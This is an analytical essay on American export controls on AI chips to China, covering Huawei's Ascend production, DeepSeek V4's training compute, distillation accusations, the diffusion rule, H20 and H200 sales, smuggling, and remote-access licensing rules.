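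Huawei nearly doubles its chip output in a year and still makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the gap wider in practice.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Another half use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

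Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia when price is considered. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate answers. Chinese companies may therefore find Ascend chips good value for running models well before the chips are good for training large ones.

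The objection from 2022, that the controls would hand Nvidia's customers to Chinese rivals, applies above all to Huawei. In *Import AI 482*, from autumn 2026, Clark described the controls as "forcing" Chinese organisations onto Huawei. The trade publication Capacity agrees that the controls helped create demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, but notes that they also limit its ability to meet that demand. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment. According to Epoch AI, SMIC can fit about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, and will probably not get past this limit before 2030.

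This is close to what Gregory Allen expected when Washington restricted chips and chipmaking equipment together in 2022. Demand for Huawei's chips exceeds supply, and for now the two restrictions together are holding China back. It is harder to say how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused. The company released its first Pangu model in April 2021, before the 2022 chip rules, but it was already under American sanctions.

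Chinese developers' position could change after 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. The speed of each chip would then become the larger problem. Huawei plans to respond by stacking layers of circuits, but it won't do this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimates that its reasoning performance trails that of the best models by about three to six months.

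It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. According to AI Proem's *Part 2*, Huawei claimed only that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and DeepSeek did not disclose whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia or Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* adds that Huawei did not specify the stage of training, so its chips may have done only the less compute-intensive work that follows pre-training. In a leaked transcript, Liang reportedly said DeepSeek's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series.

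Ascend chips can do the later stages of training. A group that included Huawei reported in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) that it had post-trained the V4 models on them. It used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for V4-Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Ascend chips can also run V4. Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei had its newest chips ready for the model on the day of release. But DeepSeek did not have enough of them. Capacity reports that DeepSeek expected supply constraints to last until Huawei increased production, and expected to cut V4-Pro's price then.

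The shortage also seems to have limited the size of the training run. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which works out at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the total for V3 16 months earlier. Frontier training runs growing fivefold a year would have grown more than eightfold in that time. V4-Pro's pre-training took about half the compute needed for a model of GPT-4's generation, which dates from 2023. These figures exclude post-training, which may have been substantial. Even so, DeepSeek got within months of the frontier with remarkably little compute. Better design explains some of this, and American officials think there is another reason.

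### The distillation accusations

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, though it is not illegal in itself. Distillation is also routine. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one model.

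Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from American models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed US official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation can pass on skills such as reasoning, but it cannot explain why V4 needs far less compute than its predecessor to process long texts, because that saving comes from the model's design.

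If the official is right, though, Chinese developers would be reaching near-frontier performance without frontier compute, which weakens the case for chip controls because they would be achieving less than Washington hoped. But the case is also strengthened, because those developers would depend on American companies to train stronger models first and might find it hard to take the lead. Either way, restricting compute does not protect what a model reveals to its users, as Clark pointed out in January 2025.

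American models may also help China with its hardware. Software is one of Huawei's weak points. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes vLLM, a popular program for running models, as having only some of its Nvidia features in the version for Huawei's Ascend chips. In issue 482, Clark covered AscendGYM, a Chinese test of how well AI models can speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations. He thought such work could narrow the gap with Western chips. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best at improving the software for Huawei's chips.

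## Licences, H20 sales and smuggling

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 mainly restricted sales to China and to countries that might pass chips on to it. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. One reason for the rule was that Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in places the earlier rules did not cover.

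### The diffusion rule

Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes three groups of countries.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India and almost two dozen NATO members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that under an agreement with Washington |
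| Bottom | Adversaries, including China | Effectively none |

A company based in a middle-group country could import chips beyond the cap if it met American security standards. American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

The rule would also require a licence to export a closed model's weights, the trained parameters that its developer keeps private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted open-weight models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model had reached the threshold, which would rise automatically as open-weight models improved.

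A middle-group country could have trained a model at the weights threshold of 10²⁶ operations without exceeding its chip cap, since 50,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would complete that many operations in about two months. The cap would have become more restrictive each year as frontier training runs grew.

Experience with the United Arab Emirates was part of the case for the rule. The 2023 rules required licences for chips sent there, and Washington granted some only after months of negotiation. The Emirati company G42 had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. American officials liked the result but could not repeat the process for every country, so they wanted standard terms. BIS also recognised that American developers might need large clusters abroad, which a simple ban would have prevented.

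Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued on strategic grounds that countries facing caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet export many AI chips, and Huawei's small output supports that claim.

The rule was harder to justify to the countries facing caps, many of them American allies. Carnegie warned that they might see it as a way to entrench American companies. In a later article, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping the groups but giving India, Israel and Poland better terms.

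### Anthropic's filing and Clark's newsletter

Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, objected to an exemption for orders below about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million. BIS would not review these orders or count them towards a country's cap. The concern was reasonable, because one exempt order could have been nearly as large as the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

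Anthropic's evidence that earlier controls had worked is less convincing. The company cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 the compute used in Chinese training runs had grown threefold a year, compared with fivefold for American runs. But BIS issued its first chip rule in October 2022, almost a year after the slowdown began.

Clark sounded less certain in his newsletter that spring. In an essay in *Import AI 410* (2025), he imagined a busy senior official who has just learned that AI might kill everyone, and described the drawbacks of each possible response. He wrote that export controls hurt a very large industry financially and add to geopolitical tension, and that "everyone will get very mad about anything you do here". Some experts, he predicted, will think the official went too far and others not far enough. He did not mention the diffusion rule in the essay or say whether the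 benefits of export controls outweighed their drawbacks.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* reports that officials promised a "much simpler" replacement. The law firm expected separate deals with individual governments and warned that differing terms could make it easier for chips to reach China.

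### The H20 and the case for refusing to sell it

A month earlier, the administration had begun requiring a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*. According to Anthropic's filing, Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion, and Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million before the restriction.

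A million H20s can do only as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s. But the H20 is much better at running models than at training them. In *Ban the H20*, Somala argued that American controls had focused on training hardware and overlooked the growing importance of running models.

The H20's advantage over the H100 comes from its faster memory. To generate each token, a chip has to read every parameter it uses. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can generate about 48 tokens per second. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because one pass through the parameters then produces a token for each user, and the H20's slow arithmetic becomes the limit.

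Clark appeared before the House committee on China on 25 June 2025 as Anthropic's head of policy. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he called for stronger chip controls, better enforcement and export restrictions on "certain model weights". He said the existing controls had been "deeply consequential" in constraining China. He did not discuss the H20, which Nvidia could not sell to China at the time.

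The administration reversed its H20 decision in July. By August, Nvidia was selling the chip again and the government was taking a 15 percent fee, according to *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025).

That September, Clark told the committee in written answers, published as *Questions for the Record* (2025), that Anthropic was "very concerned" by the decision. He cited an estimate by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the H20 runs models about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and 20 percent faster than the H100. The 20 percent figure matches the difference in memory speed between the H20 and the H100.

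Clark also claimed that H20s would let Chinese developers train and deploy leading models in weeks rather than years. This is doubtful for training, because V3 took about two months to train on H800s and would need about a year on the same number of H20s. But Chinese companies could make up for this by using more chips, and they were ordering more than a million.

He was less careful when he told the committee that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had admitted to a "4x compute disadvantage". Liang was estimating a gap in efficiency, which doesn't show how many chips Chinese developers have.

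### The case for selling

Sales to China bring Nvidia revenue that it can spend on better chips, and the US government takes a share. Supporters of the sales also hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to help Huawei fix its chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

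The argument is strongest if each Nvidia chip replaces a Huawei one. At present it mostly doesn't, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. An imported chip therefore adds to China's total compute. It might still slow Huawei's progress in software, but that benefit would take years to appear, and China can use the extra compute immediately.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also argues that the American plan to keep China "hooked" on American technology conflicts with Beijing's push for self-reliance. Events in 2026 support this objection.

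### The H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on total processing performance and memory speed. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and industry figures for the H20.

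| | H20 | H100 | H200 | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 21,000 |
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 | 6,500 |

The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic and also has faster memory. Anyone who had defended H20 sales by arguing that the chip was poor for training could not make that argument for the H200.

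Under BIS's conditions, Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it had shipped to US customers, and sales to China could not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

The H200s also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them.

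Washington approved sales of Nvidia H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that it let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

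The trade has since stopped, at least for now. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had ended and gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

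Those 600,000 chips have about two-thirds the computing power of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing was therefore withholding a large amount of compute from Chinese companies that were short of it. Selling chips had not kept China dependent on Nvidia, as American supporters of the sales had hoped it would, and the Chinese government seemed to want the H200 less than American opponents had feared.

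### How much smuggling there is

TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025) summarises an interview with Tim Fist, who works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The summary, which gives no method, estimates that about 100,000 controlled chips reached China through the black market in 2024, worth anywhere from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

Anthropic's figures for exempt orders imply a price of about $23,500 per H100. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $2.4 billion, at the upper end of the range. They could do about two-thirds as much arithmetic as the million H20s that Nvidia sold legally in 2024. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling that year was substantial but supplied less computing power than legal sales did.

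Anthropic's filing lists several smuggling cases, some of which have little to do with AI. In one, customs stopped a traveller with about 200 ordinary Intel processors. In another, a South Korean company sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, a hundredth of the price of an H100. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the filing's more colourful stories as "tall tales" and said American firms should concentrate on innovation.

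The filing's strongest example is a fraud case in Singapore, where Anthropic says prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. In his written answers, Clark listed the scheme among "documented operations" without saying it was an allegation. Even if the whole sum had been spent on H100s, it would have bought fewer than 17,000, so it would take about six cases of this size to account for Fist's estimate.

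In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some exported and some stopped on the way.

BIS has few resources for this work. Clark supported a proposal to give the bureau $303 million for a year, which is less than the value of the alleged Singapore scheme.

### Checking where chips are

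Some proposals would use the chips themselves to help enforce export controls. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended using existing technology against illegal re-exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips.

One location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area. A slow reply proves little, since an ordinary network delay looks the same as a long distance.

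Such a check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had left the country, but not who was using a chip that had stayed.

### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

Chinese companies can also get compute without importing chips, by using data centres abroad. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had raised doubts about whether overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. Some might have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the diffusion rule and still applied.

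A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the separate problem of renting time on someone else's chips. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across chips, or about 760 H100s. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into such a data centre, and the requirement also applies if its owner takes on Chinese customers later.

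The threshold is low by frontier standards, but 760 H100s running at 40 percent utilization could perform as many operations in about four months as V3's pre-training required.

BIS also anticipated that a company might spread the work over several sites, so the rule adds together the compute of "linked data centers" that share resources and operate as one. This could cover a cloud company that trains one model across its own buildings. It is less clear how the rule applies when a customer splits a training run among several unconnected providers, none of which can see the whole run.

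Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

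The new rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, although Clark had asked Congress in 2025 to restrict some weights. For chips, the government has brought back part of the older system, replacing caps for most of the world with licence requirements for five suspect countries.
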